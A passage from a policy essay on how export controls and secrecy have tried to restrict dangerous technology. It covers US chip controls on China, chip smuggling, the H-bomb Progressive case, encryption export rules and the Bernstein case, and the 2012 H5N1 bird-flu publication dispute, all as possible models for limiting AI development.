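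The controls probably explain a large part of this gap, though nobody has measured how much. Without them, China would probably still have trailed in chipmaking, and its companies might have spent less on data centres than American ones, but they could have bought Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. If Chinese companies had been free to buy even a fraction of that number each year, they could have built sites much larger than Horinger.

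### Delay in chips and delay in models

Chinese developers remain close to the frontier despite the shortage. Parekh (2026), a commentator writing in *AI*, estimates the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine as Washington and American developers cut off sources of help such as smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own. Even a nine-month lead in models would be much shorter than a lag of more than two years in data centres.

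Better training methods also help developers who have fewer chips. MIRI's draft treaty cites a rate of improvement that cuts the computation needed for training to a third each year. At that rate, a site with a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity could, in about 2.4 years, train what Colossus 2 can train today (3^2.4 ≈ 14). Colossus 2 could train more capable systems by then, so China would remain behind. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous system, the controls only delay its development.

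On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published performance figures for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newest chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the company said these chips already handle substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first part of a reply was 277 milliseconds. This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can serve customers at scale, but not that they can train a leading model, which is harder. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes an earlier DeepSeek model's delay to the use of Huawei chips.

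In Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), a Chinese government researcher suggests that serving customers with Huawei chips would free better chips for developing the next generation of models. Chinese companies could then do more development with a limited stock of Nvidia chips.

### Smuggling

China's own chips depend partly on foreign parts that get past the controls. An examination of Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a third of them (510,000) with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

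Nvidia's chips have leaked as well. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also insisted Nvidia had obeyed the export controls.

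Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted chips to China. In October 2023 BIS had barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later a newly created Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without licences because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang testified that he had not known of any diversion at the time.

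McGuire, who favours strict controls, complains that Huang did not say how many chips Megaspeed received. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much smuggling has weakened the controls. If most of the chips reached Chinese companies, estimates based on Huawei's output considerably understate China's computing power. The case also shows how much enforcement depends on companies that profit from selling the chips. McGuire wants investigators to trace the chips to particular data centres.

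### The allies' objections

Dutch ministers object to the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and his foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but European officials have made the same points in public. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

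Europe would bear most of the cost. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, could lose business too.

Supporters of the bill can answer that withholding a critical technology is useful only if every supplier withholds it. Huawei's manufacturing partner makes its chips with DUV machines, so a Dutch decision to keep selling and repairing them weakens restrictions that already apply to American companies. ASML also uses American parts, and a seller may reasonably set conditions on what customers do with its goods. This justifies some American influence over ASML's exports, but it is a poor justification for controlling a machine because of one microchip inside it. Šefčovič's reply that there is "no leakage" from Europe misses the issue, because the bill targets sales that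 Dutch law allows. Washington could make a stronger case by compensating the companies that lose sales and giving allied governments a vote on the limits.

### Substitutes

Another objection is that the controls encourage China to build replacements. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips will help Huawei improve its own, which are harder to use. They would have little reason to do this if they could buy Nvidia's. DeepSeek has now published its code for running models on Huawei chips, so others can use it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have also begun to power training runs. If this continues, the United States will eventually lose both the market and its leverage.

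China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, though. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to manufacture, and so far the second effect appears larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because China cannot buy EUV machines. That prediction assumes the controls on machines and memory hold, which is why those controls matter more in the long run than the controls on finished chips.

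### Security and profit

Critics also doubt that the policy is about security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits by endangering national security, and asking why the government had let him. A payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip any less dangerous in Chinese hands, so it is fair to ask whether the government, which takes a share of chip sales, is also putting money ahead of security.

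Defenders of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This argument has some merit for older chips, but the H200 was far better than anything Huawei could make. Commercial motives cannot fully explain US policy, since the controls have cost Nvidia and American toolmakers many billions of dollars in sales.

A bigger weakness of the controls as a model for AI safety is that they were designed to preserve an American lead. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, described a race that would have a winner. The rules restrict China's computing power but do not limit the size of American training runs. They may still reduce the danger if the United States is the more careful developer, or if a longer lead gives it time for safety work. But if it used the lead only to develop AI faster, coercing other countries would not have made anyone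 safer.

### China's rare-earth rules

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, and carmakers, weapons makers and chip-equipment companies depend on them. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some car factories abroad soon had to stop work. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, later said that the US had needed to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of these materials.

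In October 2025 China announced rules that closely resembled the foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product from one foreign country to another if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The rules also covered goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and China said it would review exports for advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later China and the United States reached a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

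Washington had shown Beijing how to write a rule that covers foreign-made goods, and had given it a reason to write one. American officials could reply that China had already used rare earths to put pressure on Japan in 2010 and might have done so again without any chip controls. Even so, Washington cannot easily defend controlling a Taiwanese chip because it was made with an American machine while objecting when China controls a German motor because it contains a Chinese magnet.

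China's countermeasure also helped persuade the United States to relax its own controls, which European protests have not done. Other countries can open mines and refineries, but these take years to build, so China's leverage should last for some time. Allies that adopt American controls are exposed to the same retaliation, often with smaller stockpiles and less to offer Beijing in return.

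## Earlier attempts to suppress knowledge of the hydrogen bomb and encryption

The chip controls restrict objects that only a few companies can make. Twice in the late twentieth century, the US government tried to control knowledge that private citizens already had. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and until 2000 it required licences to send most strong encryption software abroad.

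### The born-secret rule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category of Restricted Data. Since 1954 this has covered "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. According to *Security Classification of Information*, by the classification specialist Quist, information that fits this definition is secret from the moment it exists, and the government can only declassify it. Such information is called "born secret" or "born classified".

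The rule also applies to people who have never worked for the government. A physicist who designed a weapon at home would break the law by showing the design to a colleague without clearance. An early draft of the act would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only technical information, but legislators found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 also pushed them towards strict control.

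Private publishers and companies have usually complied when the government asked them to withhold information or stop research. In 1950 Scientific American cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up research on uranium centrifuges. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) says the government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001, in a case involving a method of enriching uranium with lasers. It calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

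### The Progressive case

In 1978, The Progressive, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months, he worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb by reading public sources, visiting weapons plants with official permission and interviewing employees. He and his editors wanted to show that the secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

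In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government asked a court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance.

Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that, to the court's knowledge, it was the first of its kind in American history. Bethe testified for the government that nobody had published the main concepts. A defence expert replied that any competent physicist could work them out from an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Warren accepted that some of the material was public but found that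 no earlier publication had correctly described the type of design the United States used.

He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires advanced industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country save time by avoiding dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who had not fully allowed for the way neutrons from one fission can cause others, an oversight nobody noticed for about a year.

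Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct him, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result could be a nuclear war. That is a good reason to require less certainty when the possible harm is enormous. But without some estimate of how likely the harm is, the argument would justify suppressing almost any fact remotely connected to a catastrophe. Warren also found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage". This is hard to reconcile with his point about industry, since a country that used the article would still have needed years to build a bomb.

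### How the secret got out

The government normally refused to comment on articles about weapon design, so readers could not tell which guesses were correct. By suing, it confirmed that Morland was largely right, and sworn statements by the Secretary of Defense and a weapons expert confirmed this further. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about these confirmations in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

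Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, had not seen Morland's article but sent another senator his own account of the bomb. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal on 1 October with a one-word order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article came out in November.

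No higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent, though a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records that officials nevertheless defended the law to Congress. In a letter of June 1980, the Department of Energy called it "an effective legal mechanism" because the court had enforced it. When a department official claimed at a hearing that March that the law had worked, Representative Paul McCloskey objected, "It didn't suppress the information." McCloskey also asked whether the threat of the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, and a department lawyer agreed that this might be true. If so, the law mainly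 affects people who never publish, which makes its benefits and harms very hard to measure.

### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The best example of successful secrecy began in 1940, when physicists in the United States agreed to withhold important papers on nuclear fission, though no law required it. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that their programme might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result. Some historians doubt this, because German officials may also have rejected graphite because of its cost.

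The evidence on hydrogen bombs is mixed. The table shows how long each of the first five nuclear powers took to get from its first atomic test to its first full hydrogen bomb test.

| Country | First atomic test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
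| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

France had plutonium, reactors and good physicists, yet it took longer to develop a hydrogen bomb than the United States, which had to invent the weapon. Not knowing the key idea probably delayed France by several years. But China needed less than three years, also without a published design. Warren thought it significant that only five countries had the bomb after 26 years, but its cost and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also help to explain this. Only India and North Korea have claimed hydrogen bomb tests since Morland's article appeared, and many experts doubt India's claim, so publication did not lead many more countries to build the bomb.

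Practical skill is harder to leak than a design, because much of it comes from experience with materials and failed tests. After the 1946 act ended cooperation with Britain, even British scientists who had worked on the American bomb needed six years to test their own, though they spent much of that time waiting for plutonium. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years but did not build it.

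Secrecy also caused problems for the people it was meant to help. Workers on the wartime bomb project received only the information they needed for their own tasks. According to Quist, this restriction significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

### Why code was legal on paper but not on disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, so the State Department classed most encryption software as a munition, subject to the same export rules as missiles.

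In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society that publishing encryption research could break arms export rules. The rules exempted published technical data, but a footnote told authors to get government approval before publishing. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that applying such a requirement to private cryptographers was unconstitutional. For about a decade, researchers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA for review. The State Department removed the footnote in 1984, and a 1985 presidential directive said that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. These changes led to the modern exemption for published information, which now matters to developers who release AI model weights.

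The government did not extend the exemption to encryption software. A book of source code, the human-readable text of a program, could leave the country freely, but a disk with the same text needed a licence. The government reasoned that a computer could turn source code on a disk into a working program with a few keystrokes, whereas someone would have to type in or scan the code from a book. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, also made it much riskier for the government to ban a book.

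Phil Zimmermann released the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It soon spread abroad, which led to a criminal investigation that ended in 1996 without charges. US export rules restricted encryption source code in electronic form but generally not in print, so in 1997 PGP's publisher printed the source code of a new version in a set of books. Volunteers in Europe legally scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Officials had reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan, but they did not use it to stop the books.

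### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It showed how to build encryption out of a hash function, which condenses data into a short code and which the export rules did not control. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him that he needed a licence for the program, a set of plain-English instructions and his academic paper, though they later withdrew their claim over the paper. He would also have had to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, an account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported his lawsuit.

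A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech. That December, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, which still required licences. Companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found the new rules unconstitutional. They compared source code to a mathematician's equations and rejected the idea that code loses its protection as speech because it can run on a computer. They based their ruling on the licensing procedure, under which officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and applicants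 could not appeal to a court. They expressly did not hold that all software was speech. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

The procedural argument is more useful for other technologies. It would allow a narrow restriction with clear criteria, a deadline and review by a judge, but not an office that can delay publication indefinitely. The dissent also has a point, because software can do harm without anyone understanding it. But Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, so a determined foreigner could have got around the ban on disks by typing in the printed code in an evening.

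Four months later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in an order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Anyone could now publish encryption source code online after notifying the government, and companies could sell strong encryption products to most countries after a single technical review. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003. As in the case against *The Progressive*, the government gave way before a higher court settled the question.

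### What the encryption controls delayed, and what they broke

The export controls partly achieved their aim. In the 1990s, companies could easily export software with encryption only if it used short keys, often 40 bits long, so many sold a weaker version abroad or left encryption out. This delayed the adoption of strong encryption as a default feature of ordinary software and kept foreign messages easier to read. Only the intelligence agencies know how much useful information they gained as a result.

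A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a code-breaking machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, it would take about 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key and about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key. Foreign customers had good reason to buy elsewhere, and by 1999 companies in 35 other countries were offering encryption products.

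Many servers continued to support the weak export-grade keys after the law changed so that they could communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack called FREAK, which tricked modern browsers into accepting these keys. At first it threatened more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's. Two related attacks followed within a year. The government had abandoned the export control fifteen years earlier, but a rule meant to keep foreigners' messages readable still exposed Americans to criminals and foreign spies.

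### When secrecy can work

Secrecy over fission research had a good chance of working in 1940 because a few laboratories produced the important results, journal editors cooperated, and the secrecy had to last only as long as the war. Encryption, by contrast, had thousands of experts in many countries, and any of them could publish.

In the early 1970s, mathematicians at a British intelligence agency invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They told nobody outside the secret services and nobody leaked it, but American academics invented it independently within about four years and published it.

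The biggest difference between the two cases is whether people needed scarce materials. Morland's readers could not build a hydrogen bomb because they had no plutonium, while Zimmermann's users already had everything they needed to use encryption. The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty falls somewhere between these cases, since large AI models need scarce chips but many people understand the methods.

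In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists told Warren's court that recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising issues that the public badly needed to discuss. It urged the two sides to settle out of court. Warren offered them a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer to negotiate the deletions, but they did not agree to it.

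## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams of virologists obtained the kind of results that the Federation of American Scientists had warned about in 1979. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made an altered H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. The US government asked both teams to withhold details, and the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence for his paper. By the end of June 2012 both papers had appeared in full.

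Scientists disagreed about how dangerous the new viruses were. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, notes that the true death rate was probably much lower because this figure excludes unconfirmed cases. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, and virologists could not say whether it would spread as easily in people.

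### A request to leave out the details

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and prepared a paper for the journal Science. Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, passed the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government but cannot ban anything. In 2005 the board had supported publication of two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic.

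This time, in December 2011, the board unanimously advised against publication unless the authors removed some details of their methods. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the members wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but did not want to enable anyone to make the virus.

Both teams reluctantly agreed. The journals said they would comply if scientists with a legitimate need could still get the details, and US officials promised to try to set up a secure system for sharing them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers began a voluntary moratorium on such experiments.

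### How selective sharing triggered export controls

The sharing plan soon ran into export law. Basic research results are normally exempt from export controls, but in the United States the exemption lasts only while researchers share their results openly. According to NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo*, the two teams lost this protection when they agreed to a voluntary request to limit access, and both American and Dutch controls then applied to their papers. The teams now needed licences to carry out the plan to send the details to health officials around the world.

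In February the Dutch government licensed a small group of experts to read the details of Fouchier's work at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva. When the US board met again in March, its staff had to obtain special licences from the Dutch and US governments for the foreign experts who attended. These experts could read the revised papers only as printed copies, which they had to hand back.

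Most of the flu experts and health officials at the WHO meeting considered selective sharing unworkable, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They called for full publication after a campaign to explain the research to the public. Flu researchers have a professional interest in openness, but they were also well placed to know which laboratories would need the details.

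Even without export law, officials would have had to decide who could read the details. Laboratories that look for new flu strains operate in many countries, including some that the US government distrusts, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of passing the details on. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with 50 readers and about 63% with 1,000. A short list would make a leak less likely but exclude many of the people the system was supposed to help.

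These problems were serious, but officials also had only about three months to solve them. Governments could have agreed beforehand on a list of trusted laboratories and a standing export licence for sending them sensitive findings. The 2012 attempt shows that such a system is hard to improvise once a paper is ready to publish, but it is weaker evidence that no system could work.

### The board's reversal

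On 30 March 2012 the NSABB reversed its advice. Its members had read revised versions of both papers, heard new data that were not public and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The table shows how each side of the 12 to 6 vote saw Fouchier's revised paper.

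| Question | Twelve members | Six members |
|---|---|---|
| Could it soon help someone cause harm? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and airborne | Yes, because they seemed to be airborne and as harmful as the original strain |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains | Not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading one |
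| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes, by damaging the international cooperation that pandemic planning needs | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing would probably not be fully realised in the near term |

The written findings do not fully explain the change of mind. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had informed the members that "legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing the details with only some people, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) also reports that he called this a major factor in the reversal. The 12-to-6 vote shows that most members preferred full publication to none, but not that they preferred it to the plan they had supported in December. All 18 agreed on the critical need for a way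 to give controlled access to sensitive research.

### Why a manuscript needed an export licence

The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April, but Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to Science. The Dutch government said he needed a licence under EU Regulation 428/2009, which controls exports of dual-use items. The items it lists include highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. The regulation also covers "technology", meaning specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, and it counts emailing that information outside the EU as an export. On this reading, emailing a journal in Washington a description of how to make the virus was an export. According to Enemark, no European government had previously required a permit to submit a manuscript to a journal.

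The Dutch government focused on submission because of timing. Fouchier told NPR that once Science had the paper, the First Amendment would give the journal a right to publish it, so the Netherlands had to act while the paper was still in Rotterdam.

Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without a licence, which could have brought a prison sentence of up to six years or a €78,000 fine. He then applied for one under protest. Government officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April, and four days later the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, Henk Bleker, granted the licence. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), Bleker's reasons included the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. Kawaoka's paper appeared in Nature in May and Fouchier's in Science in June.

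### The Dutch court cases

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The regulation exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and his lawyers argued that both exemptions applied. They said that other scientists had already described the methods and that the team only wanted to understand how the virus could become transmissible between mammals.

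In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that courts should read the exemptions narrowly because preventing the spread of weapons was a priority of the regulation. The paper went beyond known methods, and the court took Science's willingness to publish it as a sign that the work was new. The regulation defines basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim", and the judges considered making H5N1 airborne a practical goal. They added that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic, because letting them do so would undermine the Netherlands' duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to control materials and technology for biological weapons.

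The court was right that an exemption is of little use if anyone can grant it to themselves. Its other reasoning is less convincing. Almost every paper that a good journal accepts contains something new, so under a test based on novelty, very few manuscripts would be in the public domain before publication. And making the virus airborne was arguably a way to answer the basic question of whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals at all. But Fouchier had weakened his own case, because the arguments that made publication seem worthwhile also made the research look applied. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen points out that Fouchier called the work fundamental in this debate but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find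 vaccines.

In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the work was basic research. The judges said the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no harm that a court could remedy.

The Dutch government thought the outcome vindicated its approach, but van der Bruggen concludes that the 2013 ruling no longer has any force. He reports a common view that scientists still need a licence, and that anyone who disagrees should go to court before applying. This is unattractive to a scientist in a hurry to publish, since the Dutch litigation took about three years. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions, so the legal question remains open, as it did after the Progressive and Bernstein cases.

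The licence rule also has gaps. Van der Bruggen notes that an author who published in a Dutch journal would not formally be exporting anything, even though readers elsewhere could see the article within minutes. Conference talks and conversations raise the same problem. In CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, Fouchier says that the list did not cover H7N9, a different bird flu virus that had infected 135 people in China and killed 43. He also estimates that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits if governments applied the rule consistently. They have not, which makes the rule less burdensome but less predictable.

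### The case for withholding the methods

Supporters of censorship could point out that a pathogen multiplies by itself and may spread to people who had no say in its creation. Morland's readers needed plutonium to build a hydrogen bomb, but a laboratory can increasingly make a virus from a written description, without a physical sample. In 2002 American scientists published an account of how they had made live polio virus from DNA they ordered over the internet.

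Fouchier and two colleagues argued that publication added nothing to the danger because similar methods were already in print. Enemark replies that a paper, as well as releasing data, gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs to use it.

Publication is dangerous even if no terrorist uses it, because it encourages other laboratories to repeat the work, and some will be less careful than the one in Rotterdam. Enemark cites an estimate by the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of somebody accidentally becoming infected through such research approaches 20% over ten years. If publication doubled the amount of this work and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to about 36% (1 − 0.8²). Such an infection could start a pandemic, though most would not.

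Imperiale has therefore argued that when the risks are uncertain, scientists who want to publish should have to show that the risks are insignificant. Enemark considers this too cautious, partly because a flu pandemic, unlike some environmental damage, eventually ends and governments can reduce its effects. This reason is weak because the deaths are permanent. A better objection is that withholding research can also contribute to a pandemic, so secrecy is not always the more cautious choice.

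### The case for publishing

H5N1 was already circulating in poultry and occasionally infecting people, and it could have become more contagious naturally. Fouchier argued that scientists who knew what to look for might detect a dangerous strain early enough to eradicate it. If that failed, they could at least test vaccines and drugs before a pandemic, which might save months. Editors of both journals stressed that responsible flu researchers needed the full details to protect the public.

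Publication may also help attackers less than it seems. According to research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that Enemark cites, weapons programmes depend heavily on how people organise and manage their work, which does not transfer easily, so someone who follows the published instructions might still fail.

The critics' strongest reply was that health services could not use the information in time. Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, doubted that surveillance could spot an emerging virus soon enough to stop it, or that existing vaccines and drugs were good enough if it did. The research still had some use. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published an inventory of genetic changes to watch for in H5N1. But much of the value came from knowing that the virus could adapt to mammals at all, which Fouchier had already announced in Malta. The disputed details were useful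 to a smaller number of specialists, so the case for full publication depended on whether those specialists could get the details another way.

Nobody had good estimates of the risks or benefits of publication. If publication added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 10 million people, it would cause 100 expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 100,000 lives in a natural pandemic would offset those deaths, so an error of a factor of ten in either probability would determine whether publication was expected to save lives overall. Enemark adds that officials cannot weigh public health against national security on a single scale, but this seems less of a problem here because both sides were mainly trying to prevent deaths from influenza.

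### Who should decide

Enemark prefers a proportionality test, under which a restriction must offer some real protection and be the least intrusive way to achieve it. European law made the test hard to apply because a government could only license full publication or refuse to. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete findings to named recipients. The government would also give the findings and the list of recipients to every member state of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding weapons research.

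His permit would have been a clear improvement on the choice Bleker faced. But giving the full methods to every member government would keep them secret only from outsiders, and only if no official leaked them. It would do little to stop a state that wanted a biological weapon.

Scientists are poorly placed to decide alone. Fouchier served on the advisory board for the 2007 Dutch biosecurity code of conduct and believed that his experiment complied with it. Van der Bruggen does not accuse him of bad faith, and explains that such codes make researchers think about the issues but do not settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable. Daniel Patrone and colleagues surveyed 127 journal editors in 27 countries and found reason to expect that editors would be reluctant to withhold papers unless somebody could identify legitimate readers and get the information to them.

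Governments have access to intelligence that scientists and editors lack, but they have reasons to be overcautious, since voters are more likely to blame them for an attack than for a vaccine that nobody developed. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted a permanent commission that researchers could consult throughout a project. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. An independent body would have been better, ideally with a deadline and a right of appeal, which the American judges had found lacking in the encryption rules. But even the members of an independent national body answer to one country, while all countries bear the risk.

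### The countries that supply the viruses

People in poorer countries had a particular claim to the research because much of it depended on viruses from their outbreaks. Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories around the beginning of 2007, when it had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, and expected that most Indonesians could never afford it. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory.

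After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under this agreement, countries share virus samples, and companies that use them contribute money, vaccines or other help in return. Enemark reports that in March 2012 Francis Collins, the NIH director, warned the US board that restricting the H5N1 data might endanger the framework. If countries believed that richer ones were withholding useful findings, they might stop sharing samples, and researchers everywhere would lose track of how the virus was changing.

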